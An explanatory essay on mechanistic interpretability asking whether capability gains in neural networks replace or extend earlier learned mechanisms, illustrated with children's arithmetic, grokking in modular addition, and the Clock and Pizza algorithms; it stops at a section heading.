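# Whether capability gains replace learned mechanisms or extend them

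## What counts as replacing a mechanism and what counts as extending it

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network does well on its examples. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out what computation the resulting weights perform, and most of its results describe one network at one moment. As a network improves, it may build on the computation it already had, or it may drop that computation and do the task another way.

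Human arithmetic offers examples of both. A child who knows the single-digit sums by heart still uses them after learning column addition. To add 36 and 59, she recalls that 6 and 9 make 15, writes the 5 and carries the 1. The new method contains the old one, so the gain is an extension. *Categorical and continuous*, a study of brain activity during multi-digit addition, also suggests that recall of memorized sums may play a part in longer problems. A child who stops counting on her fingers, however, seems to have replaced a method.

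Children who stop counting on their fingers may not have replaced the mechanism they use to add. Krenger, Bagnoud and Thevenot (2026), in *The Evolution of Finger Counting Strategies in Addition*, followed 207 children at Swiss schools from age four and a half to seven and a half and filmed them adding. Most began by raising fingers for both numbers and counting them all. Later, many kept one number in mind and counted on from it, so they solved 3 + 2 by counting "four, five" on two fingers. Krenger and colleagues interpret this sequence as counting gradually becoming mental. If they are right, a child who stops using her fingers may still be doing the same count silently. She would have replaced the mechanism only if she recalled the answer instead of counting.

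It is hard to tell from behavior alone whether a mechanism has been replaced or extended. Psychologists still disagree about whether adults recall 2 + 3 or count it out very fast. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, defend fast counting against critics who see no reason to abandon recall. Díaz-Barriga Yáñez, Longo and colleagues (2023), in *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development*, scanned the brains of 128 people, from eight-year-olds to adults, as they did small sums. If recall replaces counting, the regions whose activity rises with the size of the sum at age eight or nine should stop responding that way in older people. If counting merely becomes automatic, they should continue to. One region, in the intraparietal sulcus, did continue, and more strongly with age, but only for sums in which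 both numbers were four or less. This favors automatic counting for the smallest sums, but it isn't decisive, because one brain region could carry out two procedures and the study compared different people at different ages. Studies of neural networks should still follow this design, by finding what produces the answer early in training and checking whether it still does so later.

### The parts of a language model

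Most current language models are transformers, a network design that Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, set out for newcomers. Text enters as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The network turns every token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector and leaves what was there in place:

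$$h_i^l = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^l + f_i^l$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector for token $i$ after layer $l$. $a_i^l$ comes from the layer's attention heads, which bring in information from the current and earlier tokens. $f_i^l$ comes from the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one token's vector at a time. Each neuron in the MLP outputs one number, which grows when the vector contains a certain pattern. Because each layer adds its output to the vector, a head in layer 2 can supply information directly to an MLP in layer 5.

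After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a higher probability that the token comes next. Each run through all the layers, called a forward pass, yields one token, so a fifty-token answer takes fifty passes. Researchers can see a computation appear or fade during training by comparing checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at different points.

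A circuit is a subset of a network's parts that accounts for most of its behavior on a task. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has 144 attention heads, and the circuit one team found for a task about names contains 26 of them. A mechanism is the parts together with the steps they carry out that cause the model's answers. For example, if a text has already contained the surname "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", some models continue with "urs" when "D" appears again. They do this with a circuit of two heads. In the mechanism, the first head records, at the position of "urs", that "D" came just before it, and the later head uses that record to find the position and raise the logit of "urs".

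### Algorithms and the parts that run them

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels for explaining a system that processes information, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The computational level concerns the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level concerns the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) gives an example from grammar. A computational claim is that a model completes sentences correctly. An algorithmic claim is that it finds the subject, determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb. An implementation claim is that a certain set of neurons encodes whether the subject is singular or plural.

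Networks can match at one of these levels and differ at another. Two networks may agree on every sum while using different algorithms, or they may run the same algorithm in different heads. Philosophers call the idea that one function can be carried out in several ways multiple realizability. *Multiple Realizability* (Polger, 2024) gives the example of memory, which depends on the hippocampus in humans and on structures called mushroom bodies in bees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* entry also covers a more radical version, in which a single system performs the same function by different means at different times, as a brain may after an injury. That version more closely matches a network in training. Supposed cases don't always hold up. Experimenters once rerouted the optic nerves of ferrets to the auditory cortex, and the ferrets could see, though poorly.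 But as Polger notes, the auditory cortex had grown some of the distinctive anatomy of visual cortex, so the mechanism had changed less than its location.

### Five things that can happen to a mechanism

When a network improves at a task, the mechanism it had before can meet with any of five outcomes.

| Outcome | What happens | What observation would identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | A new mechanism takes over the task, and the old one stops contributing to the answer | Disabling the old parts ruins the answers early on but not later, when the answers depend on new parts that run different steps |
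| Extension | The old mechanism keeps contributing, and new parts add to it or build on it | Disabling the old parts still does damage, including to answers that only the improved network gets right |
| Reweighting | Two mechanisms coexist, and the share of the answer each supplies changes | Both contribute before and after, but the damage from disabling each one grows or shrinks |
| Re-implementation | Different parts of the network come to carry out the same algorithm | The same intermediate results turn up, and do the same work, in other heads or neurons |
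| Relocation | Steps once done inside the network move into text that the model writes before it answers | Altering the written steps changes the answer, while disabling the parts that used to do those steps no longer does |

Replacement and re-implementation are easy to confuse because the old parts stop being used in both, so telling them apart requires examining the algorithm. Reweighting gradually becomes replacement as one method's share of use approaches zero, and the Swiss children show that the in-between state can last for years. Among those who used their fingers, mental methods accounted for 51% of problems at age four and a half and 80% at seven and a half, while raising fingers for both numbers fell from 21% to 4%. At age six, 43 of the 112 children who used their fingers did so in more than one way within a single session. The children may also be an example of relocation in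 reverse, since they move steps from an outside aid into the head.

Whether a change counts as replacement or extension also depends on the task, so a claim of either is of little use unless the task is specified. Before learning column addition, a child might have solved 36 + 59 by counting up from 36. The written method replaces counting for two-digit sums, but the child still solves 6 + 9 the same way as before.

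### Three routes to a more capable model

Developers can make a model more capable by training a network for longer, training a larger one, giving an already trained model further training, or giving it more computation when it answers. Evidence about one of these methods may not apply to another because they affect the weights differently.

In longer training, each checkpoint's weights develop from those of the previous checkpoint, so an attention head is still the same head a thousand steps later and researchers can follow it. Grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and generalizes to unseen ones only much later, is a finding about a single network followed through training. A larger model normally starts from random weights, so no part of it develops from any part of the smaller model. Saying that scale "replaced" a mechanism then means only that the large model does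 the task differently from the small one, not that a mechanism was dropped.

Deciding whether two separate models have the same circuit also takes some work. Trott, in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, points out that the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary, so matching numbers are not evidence of a shared circuit. He proposes comparing circuits by their function, when they appear in training, their position in the stack of layers, their relations to other parts and the configuration of their weights. He tried this on a very simple kind of head, one that attends to the token just before the current one. He tracked such heads through training in Pythia, a family of open models with public checkpoints, using four sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters (individual weights) and nine random starts for each size. The heads emerged at closely matching times across random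 starts and at fairly similar times across sizes. In larger models they appeared earlier, developed faster and attended more strongly to the previous token. Trott measured only where the heads attend and did not intervene on them, so it is likely but unproven that they share a function. Heads this simple are also close to the most favorable case for finding continuity.

Further training, like longer training, changes existing weights, but often toward a new goal, such as correct final answers instead of accurate next-token prediction. Extra computation at answer time doesn't change the weights, so the model can't learn or lose a mechanism. The extra computation can only change which existing mechanisms run, in what order and how often. So if longer training removes a memorized table of answers, it doesn't follow that a larger model ever builds such a table, or that a model stops using one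 when it writes more before answering.

### Probing, ablation and activation patching

Researchers have three main tests for what a part of a network does.

Probing means training a small classifier to read a property, such as whether the input text is in French, from the network's internal values. A successful probe shows that the information is present but not that the network uses it, because, as Rai and colleagues stress, the result is only a correlation. An old mechanism might leave readable traces long after it has stopped affecting the answer, so a probe alone could make a replacement look like an extension.

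Ablation means removing a part's contribution and checking how the output changes. For example, one might set the output of an attention head in GPT-2 Small to zero and see whether the model still ends "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If performance drops, the part may have mattered, or zero may be a value that never occurred in training and that the network cannot handle. Researchers therefore often substitute the part's average value, but the average can be just as unusual. If a part's values are spread evenly around a circle, their average is the center, where no real value falls. Resampling avoids this problem by substituting the part's value from another real input.

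Ablation can also make a part look far less important than it is, because in some models, backup heads that normally do little take over when the main heads fail. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) cites work in which the backups compensated for about 70% of the loss.

Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values. She then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites one value with its saved counterpart. If the output shifts from "Rome" toward "Paris", that value carries information about the landmark. Patching can't reveal parts of the model that treat both prompts alike, such as any that register only that the answer is a place. It also doesn't show how the model behaves on prompts outside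 the set tested. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that different ways of corrupting the input and scoring the output can lead to different results.

Copying values from a corrupted run into a clean one tests whether a part is necessary, while copying them from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether it is sufficient. Partway through a change, a network may have an old mechanism and a new one that can each produce the answer alone. Corrupting only one of them leaves the answer intact, so both look dispensable, even though restoring either one in a corrupted run brings the answer back. Heimersheim and Nanda compare such arrangements to an OR gate, which switches on when any of its inputs is on. A researcher who disables the old mechanism and sees no harm therefore hasn't yet shown a replacement. She also has to disable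 the new one, and to measure what the old one adds to the logits in an undisturbed run.

To judge a whole circuit, researchers ask how faithful it is. Faithfulness is the degree to which the circuit reproduces the full model's behavior when everything outside it is ablated. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) measures it as

$$KL(p_{base} \,\|\, p_{circuit})$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the full model's probabilities for the next token and the circuit's. It is zero when the two match exactly and grows as they part. The same work also runs the opposite test and keeps only what lies outside the circuit. If the circuit was necessary, accuracy should fall close to zero. Each of its 75 circuits also beat 100 random sets of connections of the same size. That rules out luck, though not the existence of some other circuit that would do as well.

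A circuit's faithfulness score depends on how the ablation is done. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) rescored the GPT-2 Small circuit for names under several procedures. The score changed when the ablation removed connections instead of whole parts, and it was lower with resampled values than with averages. A drop in an old circuit's faithfulness between two checkpoints is therefore evidence of a changed mechanism only if the researchers used the same ablation method both times. A high score supports the choice of parts but doesn't identify the algorithm they run.

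### Why persistence matters for forecasts

A finding about how today's model works supports a forecast about a stronger one only if the mechanism persists. Ku and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% of the time when the answer was 29, presumably because 30 appears more often in ordinary text. It is reasonable to predict that later models will also do badly on uncommon numbers if they count the way GPT-4 did, or use a method built on it that keeps the same bias. If a later model counts by a different algorithm, or writes out a running tally before it answers, the explanation may still be right about GPT-4, but it gives no reason to expect the same errors.

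## Networks that memorize modular addition and then learn a rule

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. In addition modulo 7, the hours run from 0 to 6, and five plus four is two because counting past 6 leads back to 0. There are only 49 possible sums, so a network can answer them all by storing the whole table or by learning a rule. Researchers can tell which it has done by leaving some sums out of the training data, since a network that has only stored answers will fail on those. Modular addition has become the clearest known case of one learned mechanism replacing another.

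In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers on tables for addition, division and other operations modulo 97. Each network had two layers and about 400,000 parameters. It received every number as an arbitrary symbol, so it could learn that 12 follows 11 only from the equations. In one run, a network trained on half of the division table got almost every training equation right within 1,000 steps, or weight updates. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalizing until about step 100,000 and came close to a perfect score only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues named this late generalization "grokking".

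The length of the delay depends on how much of the table the network sees. With plenty of training equations, performance on seen and unseen equations improved together. With fewer, the network still fit its training equations within 1,000 to 10,000 steps, but it took much longer to generalize. Power and colleagues also trained networks on a table of the results of combining two reorderings of five items. When the network saw 25 to 30% of that table, removing each percentage point of data increased the median time to generalize by 40 to 50%. They also plotted the output weights of a network that had learned modular addition and found that the numbers lay along a loop. This was a clue to the algorithm, but they did not work it out.

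### How the trained network adds

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out the rule learned by a transformer with one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. The network read two numbers and an equals sign and gave a logit for each possible value of their sum modulo 113. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, about 3,800, for 40,000 epochs, each consisting of one pass through the training pairs and one update. Training used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update, so a weight stays large only if it keeps reducing the loss. The loss is a measure of error that falls as the network gives more probability to the right answer. The network soon got every training pair right, but its accuracy on the other 70% stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then rose to nearly 100%.

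The finished network places the numbers 0 to 112 at equal distances around a circle, so that each number is an angle. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going past a full turn takes care of the "modulo" part. The network does this on several circles at once. On the circle with frequency $k$, counting from 0 to 112 and back to 0 goes around $k$ times, so each step of one turns the angle by

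$$w_k = \frac{2\pi k}{113}$$

The computation starts in the embedding, the table of weights that turns each token into a vector. On each circle the number $a$ sits at the angle $A = w_k a$ and the number $b$ at the angle $B = w_k b$, and the embedding stores each position as two coordinates, the cosine and the sine of the angle. The attention heads and the MLP then multiply these coordinates together to get the position of the sum, using two identities from school trigonometry:

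$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$$

Finally, the output weights compare that position with the position of every candidate answer $c$, which sits at the angle $C = w_k c$:

$$\cos(A+B-C) = \cos(A+B)\cos C + \sin(A+B)\sin C$$

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens here only when $c$ is the right answer. The logit for $c$ is a weighted sum of these cosines over the frequencies that the network uses:

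$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k(a+b-c)}{113}\right)$$

The sum 5 + 4 modulo 7 is small enough to do by hand. With $k=1$, the number 5 sits five sevenths of the way around the circle, where the cosine is −0.22 and the sine is −0.97. The number 4 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43. The first identity gives a cosine of 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 for their sum, and the second gives a sine of 0.97. Those are the coordinates of the point two sevenths of the way around, which is where 2 sits. The comparison with each candidate then gives these scores:

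| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| Score from $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Total | −1.12 | 0.40 | 2 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 |

With one frequency, the right answer, 2, scores 1 and its neighbors on the circle score 0.62. The second frequency moves those neighbors farther from 2. It also moves 5 and 6 closer, but they have low scores from the first frequency. Adding the two scores gives the right answer a total of 2 and the best wrong answers 0.40.

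With a modulus of 113, a single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right answer. At frequency 35 it scores −0.990, so adding the two scores rules it out. An answer that is off by 16 scores well at both frequencies, 0.994 and 0.961, but scores −0.56 at frequency 52. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied most closely used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. They call the algorithm Fourier multiplication. Other researchers call it the Clock algorithm to distinguish it from other ways networks can solve the task.

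Nanda and colleagues have several kinds of evidence that the network works like this. Any pattern over the numbers 0 to 112 is a sum of waves at 56 possible frequencies, and a Fourier transform finds how much of each wave the pattern contains. The embedding contained appreciable amounts of only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those. A weighted sum of five cosines accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's more than 1.4 million logits.

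The interventions are stronger evidence than the close fit, which is only a correlation. Deleting any one of the five frequencies from the logits greatly raised the loss, and deleting everything except the five lowered it by 70%. Nanda and colleagues also removed ten directions from the MLP's output, the ones that carry the five cosines and five sines, and the network then did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability. So by the end of training, the correct answers come from the rule, and whatever remains of the lookup slightly hurts performance. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, gave the same results with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies mostly differed.

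### A gradual handover behind a sudden jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, they used two methods to measure how much of the network's performance at earlier checkpoints came from it.

Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the waves that the rule produces at the five frequencies. It is low if the rule can give the right answers by itself. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the five frequencies. It is low if the network can answer those pairs without the rule. A lookup should be spread over all the frequencies, because there is no reason for thousands of separately stored answers to line up with a few regular waves. Deleting five frequencies should therefore do little harm to a lookup but a lot of harm to the rule.

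The two measures divide the training run into three phases.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

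In the first phase, the network learns its training pairs without the five frequencies. In the second and longest phase, it keeps getting the training pairs right and the unseen pairs wrong for 8,000 epochs. Meanwhile, excluded loss rises, which means the training answers depend more and more on the rule, and restricted loss falls, which means the rule alone gives increasingly accurate answers. The rule forms while the network is still using the lookup, and the two produce the training answers together.

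The rule exists well before epoch 9,400, but the network still fails on unseen pairs because the lookup adds to their logits too. The lookup has no stored answers for these pairs, so it adds noise that outweighs the rule's contribution. Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by keeping only the five frequencies at each checkpoint. The reduced network generalized earlier than the full one. Test accuracy therefore jumps late in a gradual process, when weight decay has removed enough of the lookup for the rule to determine the answer. According to *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023), the rule survives because it is more efficient than the lookup under weight decay.

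The network shifts its reliance from the memorized lookup to the rule until the rule replaces the lookup. Early in training, deleting everything outside the five frequencies the rule uses ruins the network's answers on the training data, but by the end the same deletion improves them. The two mechanisms also compute answers differently, since the rule adds angles and the lookup does not.

The measurement has some weaknesses. Excluded loss counts anything outside the five frequencies as lookup, and Nanda and colleagues did not reverse-engineer the lookup as they did the rule. They also had to finish training before they knew which frequencies to track, and they say they can't predict when the jump will come.

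The order of events seems reliable. All five of their networks finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, though the later phases came at different times. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) found the same sequence for other operations from group theory, the branch of mathematics that covers both modular addition and combining reorderings. In that paper, circuit formation lasted from about epoch 2,200 to epoch 87,000.

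A more recent experiment found hidden progress without needing to know the final frequencies. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, trained 20 networks with one hidden layer on addition modulo 31. At intervals they fitted new output weights to the hidden layer's values, using only the training pairs. They never put these weights into the network, so training was not affected. Between updates 4,500 and 12,000, every network had all its training pairs right and its training loss varied by less than 8%, while accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. The fitted weights reached 90% accuracy on unseen pairs over 3,000 updates earlier than the network's own output weights did. So the hidden layer could already support the rule while the network still gave wrong answers. However, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan used an unusual training method with updates of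 fixed length, which keep the weights moving even when the loss hardly changes. This may make hidden progress more likely.

### How the frequencies emerge

Nanda and colleagues described how the rule develops but not why a network settles on some frequencies and drops others. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of this for a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention. That network's final solution differs in detail from the transformer's, but it also consists of waves.

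Each neuron has input weights, one for every number it might receive, and output weights, one for every answer it might support. At the start both are random, and a random list of weights is a mixture of waves at every frequency. Training turns the mixture into a single wave. For a given neuron and frequency, let $\alpha$ be the height of the wave in the input weights and $\beta$ its height in the output weights. The waves also have phases, $\phi$ for the input and $\psi$ for the output, which say how far each wave is shifted sideways. Since $a$ and $b$ both pass through the input wave, each contributes the shift $\phi$ once, and the neuron supports the right answer best when $\psi = 2\phi$. He and colleagues call the gap $D = 2\phi - \psi$ the misalignment. While the weights are small, the three quantities change at these rates, where $p$ is the modulus:

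$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx 2p\,\alpha\beta\cos D \qquad \frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx p\,\alpha^2\cos D$$

$$\frac{dD}{dt} \approx -p\left(4\beta - \frac{\alpha^2}{\beta}\right)\sin D$$

When $D$ is close to zero, $\cos D$ is close to 1 and both waves grow. The taller they are, the faster they grow and the faster their misalignment shrinks, so a small initial advantage becomes a large one. No other frequency appears in these equations, so the frequencies in a neuron don't interfere with one another at this stage. The one that comes to dominate is the one whose waves happened to start tall and well aligned. He and colleagues prove that if all the waves start at the same height, the frequency with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. They compare this to a lottery in which the random starting weights are the tickets.

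The equations also help explain why the rule forms slowly and then quickly. Nanda and colleagues had guessed that each part of a circuit is of little use until the other parts exist, so improving any one part barely lowers the loss at first. In the equations, the growth of the input and output waves each depends on the height of the other, which puts the same idea in a form one can calculate.

In *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2024) prove that in wide enough networks of a similar kind, the solution with the widest margin between right and wrong answers has one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency across the network. This makes single-frequency neurons a natural end point for training, but the proof doesn't cover how long a network takes to get there or what it does in the meantime.

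The proofs by He and colleagues explain where the frequencies come from, but not how the network goes from memorizing to using a rule. They assume that the network trains on the entire table, which leaves no unseen pairs to distinguish generalizing from memorizing. He and colleagues rely on an experiment to study that change. The proofs also assume neurons that square their input, which is uncommon in practice.

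In that experiment, a network trained on 75% of the input pairs for addition modulo 23, with weight decay set to 2. By about step 2,200 it got every training pair right, along with roughly 70% of the test pairs. The test pairs it got right were all mirror images of training pairs, such as 4 + 9 when the network had trained on 9 + 4. The network adds the vectors for the two inputs together, so their order doesn't affect its answer. It failed completely on pairs that were new in both orders. From then until about step 10,000, the loss kept pushing the weights up while weight decay shrank the weaker frequencies in each neuron, and the test loss fell sharply. After that, the training loss was so low that weight decay caused nearly all the remaining change in the weights, and test accuracy rose slowly toward 100%.

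### Whether the rule reuses parts of the lookup

The rule may replace the lookup in producing answers but still be built partly from what remains of it. If so, the network would have replaced the mechanism that produces its answers, but the way the new one formed would be closer to an extension of the old.

In the modular addition networks that He and colleagues studied, one frequency already stood out in many neurons at the end of memorization, with noise at the others. The researchers describe the memorizing network as a "perturbed Fourier solution", an imperfect version of the rule that fits the training pairs and little else. On this account, the network then generalizes mostly by removing the noise.

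Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, comes closest to a test. Swaroop trained networks with 256 hidden neurons on 30% of the pairs modulo 97. For each neuron, he recorded the frequency and phases of the strongest wave in the weights and discarded the rest. He then built a new network with perfect waves at those frequencies and phases. Networks rebuilt from checkpoints where the original first got 99% of its training pairs right had substantial accuracy on unseen pairs, while the originals were near zero. He also trained networks with 30% of their training labels replaced by random wrong answers, which kept them from ever generalizing. These networks scored 0.40% on unseen pairs, below the roughly 1% expected from guessing, but the networks he built from them scored 95.8%. Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already in the weights during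 memorization.

His result shows that the memorizing network contains the ingredients of the rule, but not that the lookup uses them, because the rebuilt network gives every wave full strength, however faint it was in the original. Probing has the same difficulty. The waves might help produce the memorized answers, or they might develop alongside the lookup and contribute nothing until later.

The excluded loss that Nanda and colleagues measured is evidence against reuse in their transformer. It fell along with the training loss during memorization, so the network could produce its memorized answers without the five frequencies in its logits. But they deleted the frequencies only from the logits, so the embedding or the attention heads could still have learned something during memorization that the rule later built on. The two groups also used different training data, with He and colleagues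 training on 75% of a small table and Nanda and colleagues on 30% of a larger one. Memorizing most of a small table may produce a mechanism that has more in common with the rule.

The memorizing network may also ignore the order of the inputs, a regularity that the later rule keeps. *A Tale of Two Circuits* (2023) reports that before grokking, a network's accuracy on unseen pairs is above chance for addition but close to zero for division. The suggested explanation is that order doesn't matter in addition, so a network that has learned 9 + 4 may also answer 4 + 9 correctly. Such a network would not be a pure lookup table, since it answers some sums it has never seen. Power and colleagues had noticed that operations where order doesn't matter tend to need less training data, and they pointed out that a transformer can easily learn to ignore input order. The Clock algorithm ignores order too,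 so it could inherit this from the earlier stage.

No one seems to have tested reuse directly, although the experiments would take little compute. A researcher could remove the strongest wave from each neuron in a network that has just finished memorizing. If the network then gets its training pairs wrong, the lookup was using those waves. The researcher could also scramble the waves' phases, continue training, and see whether the rule takes longer to appear than in an unaltered copy. A delay would mean that the rule normally develops from the waves already there.

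### Conditions under which no handover occurs

Networks don't always memorize modular addition before they learn the rule. When Nanda and colleagues trained on 60% or more of the pairs modulo 113, the network generalized at once. With 10 or 20%, it memorized the pairs and had still not generalized after 40,000 epochs. With a modulus of 401, they could not produce grokking, in which a network memorizes first and generalizes later. The network memorized without generalizing at 5 and 10% of the pairs, and learned the rule immediately at 20%. Grokking therefore occurs only in a middle range, where the network can easily memorize the training pairs but has enough of them to eventually learn the rule.

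Repetition in the training data also matters. Nanda and colleagues trained a network to add five-digit numbers, giving it new random examples at every step. There are about ten billion such pairs, so it almost never saw one twice. Its errors on training and test examples fell together, in several sudden drops as it learned to produce different digits of the answer. When they restricted the same kind of network to 700 examples, it memorized first and grokked later. The sudden drops with fresh examples show that a skill can appear abruptly even when the network has no memorized answers to replace. Language models see much of their training text only once or a few times, so they are closer to the network trained on fresh examples, at least for that text.

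The role of weight decay is less clear. Grokking seems to require something that discourages the lookup, but weight decay is only one way to do this. Without weight decay, the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied never generalized, and its excluded loss didn't rise, so the rule apparently never formed. With a modulus of 53, they had to raise weight decay from 1 to 5 before the network would grok. But Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their division run, which generalized after a wait of nearly a million steps. Nanda and colleagues suspect that instabilities in the training procedure can have a similar effect to weight decay. They also got grokking with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training.

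Grokking may be weaker on harder versions of the task. When Li and colleagues extended modular addition to more than two numbers, grokking weakened as they added more.

Every network in these experiments was tiny and had a single task, which one short rule solves completely. Once a network has learned that rule, looking up memorized answers adds nothing. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models contain many more circuits. People use those models for harder problems, few of which have a rule that covers every case. The networks in these experiments also improved only by training longer on the same examples.

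## Whether networks that add equally well use the same algorithm

Two networks can answer every sum correctly and still compute the answers differently. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on addition modulo 59 and concluded that some used the Clock algorithm, while others used one the team named Pizza. If so, a network could change its algorithm without becoming more or less accurate. Other researchers have since argued that the two are versions of a single algorithm, so whether a switch between them would count as a replacement depends on how finely one describes what the network does.

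### Multiplying positions and averaging them

Both algorithms first place the numbers around circles. The Clock algorithm multiplies the coordinates of the two inputs, which adds their angles and gives another point on the circle. The Pizza algorithm averages the two positions, which gives the point halfway between them, inside the circle.

On a clock face, the midpoint between two numbers can reveal their sum modulo 12. The numbers 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 2. The numbers 10 and 6 also add up to 4, and their midpoint lies in the direction of 8, directly opposite 2. Every pair that adds up to 4 has its midpoint on the line through 2 and 8. Pairs that add up to 5 have theirs on a slightly rotated line, so the network only has to find the line nearest the midpoint. The regions around the lines are shaped like pizza slices.

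On a circle with frequency $k$, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

Its direction is half the angle of the sum, or the opposite of that when the first factor is negative. The network has to double the angle and ignore the flip. Absolute values do both, because $|\cos t| - |\sin t|$ is close to $\cos 2t$. They are also easy for an MLP to compute, using one neuron that responds to positive values and another that responds to negative ones. The logits for a candidate answer $c$ then differ by one factor:

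$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w_k(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is the distance of the midpoint from the center. When the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle, this distance is zero and the midpoint doesn't identify the sum. On a clock face, 1 and 7 have their midpoint at the center, and so do 2 and 8, although their sums are different. With a modulus of 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but 2 and 12 are nearly opposite on the circle with frequency 3, where the factor is only 0.03. They are near each other on the circle with frequency 17, where the factor is 0.93, so a network that uses both circles can still get the answer right.

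### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues compared two transformers that differed only in their attention. One had ordinary attention heads, which can weigh one token more than another depending on what the tokens are. In the other, they fixed the attention to weigh every token equally, so its heads could add the inputs but not multiply them.

"The Clock and the Pizza" first measures how a logit changes when each input's vector changes slightly. Changing either input has the same effect if the network averages them, but if it multiplies them, the effect of changing one depends on the other. The paper also measures distance irrelevance, which is the spread of the correct answer's logit among pairs that are equally far apart, divided by its spread among all pairs. It is near 0 if the logit depends mostly on the distance between the inputs, as the extra Pizza factor implies.

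| Measurement | Ordinary attention | Fixed attention |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of the two inputs' effects | 33.36% | 99.37% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Algorithm assigned | Clock | Pizza |

Zhong and colleagues found support for this classification by removing circles from the networks' embeddings. When they kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every pair wrong at certain distances. With three circles, it reached 91.4%. The ordinary network needed only three circles to reach 100%, and its accuracy did not depend on distance.

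Zhong and colleagues then trained many transformers with attention set between the two extremes. More freely learned attention favored the Clock algorithm, but wider networks needed more of it to use Clock instead of Pizza. The researchers suggest that attention supplies the multiplication, and that extra width strengthens the rest of the network more than attention. The measurements changed continuously between the two types, so they infer that some networks run Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. If training moved a network through such a mixture, it would be changing the weight given to each algorithm.

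One Pizza network had three further circles that suited the nearly opposite pairs. Alone, these circles got only 16.7% of answers right, and they had little effect on the network's predictions. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that the circles formed early to handle those pairs and that weight decay later shrank them. If that is right, they are the kind of leftover that can make a probe's results misleading.

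The two algorithms also do not account for most of the networks in the study. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had embeddings that formed clean circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a three-dimensional curve. Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

### The case against a separate Clock algorithm

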